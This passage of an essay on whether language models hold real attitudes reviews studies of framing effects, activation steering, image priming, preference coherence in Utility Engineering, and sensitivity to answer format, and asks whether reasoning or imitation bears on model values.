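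Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, came closer to testing valence. They had Gemma 2 9B choose a number from 1 to 3, worth that many points, and told it to earn as many points as possible. In some prompts choosing 3 would also cause pain, and in others choosing 2 would also bring pleasure. The activations perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts, starting in the first layers. Most of that separation could come from the words themselves, since a simple word count scored 0.741, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bianco and Shiller also evaluated their method on the prompts they had fitted it to.

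They then pushed the activations along the line from pain to pleasure. Without any push, the average preference for 2 over 3 corresponded to a 78% chance of choosing 2. At the strongest settings, this rose to 90% when they pushed towards pleasure and fell to 42% when they pushed towards pain. Small pushes had almost no effect, and in one layer pushing had the opposite effect. When they replaced the activations at one late position with the average for pleasure or pain, the choice didn't change at all. The model evidently represents the difference between pain and pleasure, but its choices seem to depend only weakly on that representation, at least at the places they tested.

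Risk may be easier to locate in a model's activations. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found directions related to risk from the same Gemma model's behaviour with gambles, then used them to change its choices. A natural next step would be to test whether loss wording moves the activations along those directions.

### Stable estimates and unstable choices

Zheng's main experiment, with eight GPT models, suggests that a model can have a stable view of the facts and still make choices that vary with irrelevant details. In each of six rounds, a model chose between a bond that paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. A good stock gained 75% of the time and a bad one 25%, and the model had to work out from the results which kind it had. If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its average payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, so someone who cared only about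 the average should buy it only when *p* is above 80%.

Before each choice, the models saw an unrelated image, such as a successful marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the memories it brought to mind. Positive images made the models 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the stock than negative ones. The probabilities they stated afterwards barely changed and stayed close to the correct values. The models would have earned significantly more by following their own estimates, but telling them to do so did not remove the effect.

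This resembles the human participants who knew that saving 200 people meant 400 deaths and still responded to the wording. It suggests a model can have a stable estimate but not always use it when choosing. But the models normally gave their estimates after they had chosen and seen the result. When Zheng asked for the estimate immediately after the image, the images affected both the estimates and the choices. Perhaps an image briefly influences the answer to whatever question comes next, and the estimates only looked more stable because they came later.

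The experiment also concerns beliefs about a stock, not values, and it used images instead of gain and loss wording. The result most relevant to framing is that the tone of the memories a model described accounted for the effect of the images, as we would expect if models were sensitive to polarity. The newer GPT-5 models were less affected.

### Coherent preferences and the format of the question

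There is better evidence about models' values from direct comparisons between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They represented each outcome *x* by an average value μ and a spread σ, and estimated the probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* as

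P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes have values one unit apart and each has a spread of 1, the model should choose the better one about 76% of the time.

This formula described larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The largest models had circular preferences among three outcomes, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, less than 1% of the time. Choosing at random between each pair would produce such cycles 25% of the time. The researchers could also predict the values from the models' activations, but that doesn't show that the models use them.

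Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems. In one of their examples, GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison between countries with two answer scales. On a four-point scale that forced a preference, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose neutral for every pair of countries.

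Khan and colleagues also found that reversing the order of survey answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Asking models to give reasons before rating job applications significantly changed their ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. They concluded that models largely construct their answers in response to how researchers ask, much as Slovic thought people do.

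These results can both be right because Mazeika and colleagues varied the order of the two options but used only one kind of question. Most people whose choices conflicted with the prices they gave also had a consistent ranking when researchers asked in only one way. Consistency within one format is good evidence against guessing, but it doesn't show that the same ranking would appear in another format or under gain and loss wording.

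A neutral answer from GPT-4o could mean that it has no view, or that it firmly holds that all lives are equal and expresses a slight bias only when it has to choose. Unequal numbers would help to separate these possibilities. If the choice were between saving two Americans and saving one Japanese person, with a neutral option available, a model that valued lives equally should save the two Americans. A model that still chose the neutral option might only be avoiding the subject.

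### Why reasoning models may respond less to wording

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models are less sensitive to wording. According to fuzzy-trace theory, this could be because they rely more on exact numbers and less on gist. In the disease problem, though, calculating averages isn't enough to remove the framing effect, because the averages are equal and the categorical gist can still break the tie. The model would also have to do something else, such as fill in the half of each outcome that the description leaves out, for example by writing "200 saved, so 400 die."

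If this is right, removing the numbers should bring back the framing effect, because the model can no longer calculate. Some of o3's written reasoning in Payne's experiment already looks like gist breaking a tie. In one territorial conflict, it calculated that all the options had the same average, then rejected negotiation because it "concedes half the area permanently". In another rationale, with the same averages, it chose negotiation and listed a "guaranteed territorial gain" among its advantages. Negotiation was the safe option in both cases and was worth half a point each time. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced a choice, but these explanations at least show how framing could still affect a choice when the calculated averages are equal.

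The other reading is that a model's direct answer never expressed an attitude, and reasoning lets it form a view for the first time. The instability of direct answers gives this some support, but Payne's results for Claude Sonnet 4 count against it. With reasoning, the framing effect fell only from 0.64 to 0.56 points of risk in the border dispute and from 0.44 to 0.40 in the maritime crisis. Whatever produced the direct answers seems to have still influenced the model's answers when it reasoned.

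Asking a conversational model to explain itself is also a poor substitute for reasoning training. Ge and colleagues found that a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to choosing by average payoff, but a longer mathematical explanation often moved them back. In Hwang and colleagues' study, telling models to judge objectively raised the share of changed choices to between 51% and 53%, about what we would expect if the two answers were unrelated. Vivid wording had little effect without this instruction but changed nearly as many choices with it, so the instruction probably disrupted the models' choices in general.

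Researchers could separate the two readings more easily by measuring the same model's values with and without reasoning. If the model ranked certain outcomes the same way in both cases, under several paraphrases, its direct answers would probably express something that its reasoning also used. If only the reasoned answers were consistent, the second reading would be more plausible.

### Whether imitation rules out an attitude

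People also learn values from language. A child may first learn that human life matters from parents, stories or religious teaching, and no one concludes from this that as an adult she doesn't value it. So knowing where a model's answers came from can't settle whether they express an attitude.

What the model learned matters more. A model doesn't value lives just because it recalls the usual answers to the disease problem. If recall is all it has, it would probably fail on the case with the rats, or the one with the damaged ship, where saving 200 people achieves nothing. A model that had learned a general concern for life could adjust to both cases, even if it learned that concern entirely by predicting human text. On a dispositional theory, adjusting in this way would count strongly in favour of an attitude. On a representational theory, we would also need evidence that the model stores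 such a value and uses it when it chooses.

A harder problem is that the same model can imitate people with opposite values, answering as a cautious doctor in one conversation and a reckless gambler in the next. An actor can do this too, but we can find out what he values by watching him offstage. For a model, the nearest equivalent is its behaviour when nobody has given it a role. Researchers would need to show that, without a role, the model evaluates outcomes the same way across many conversations and wordings, and that this evaluation explains its choices better than the prompt's tone does.
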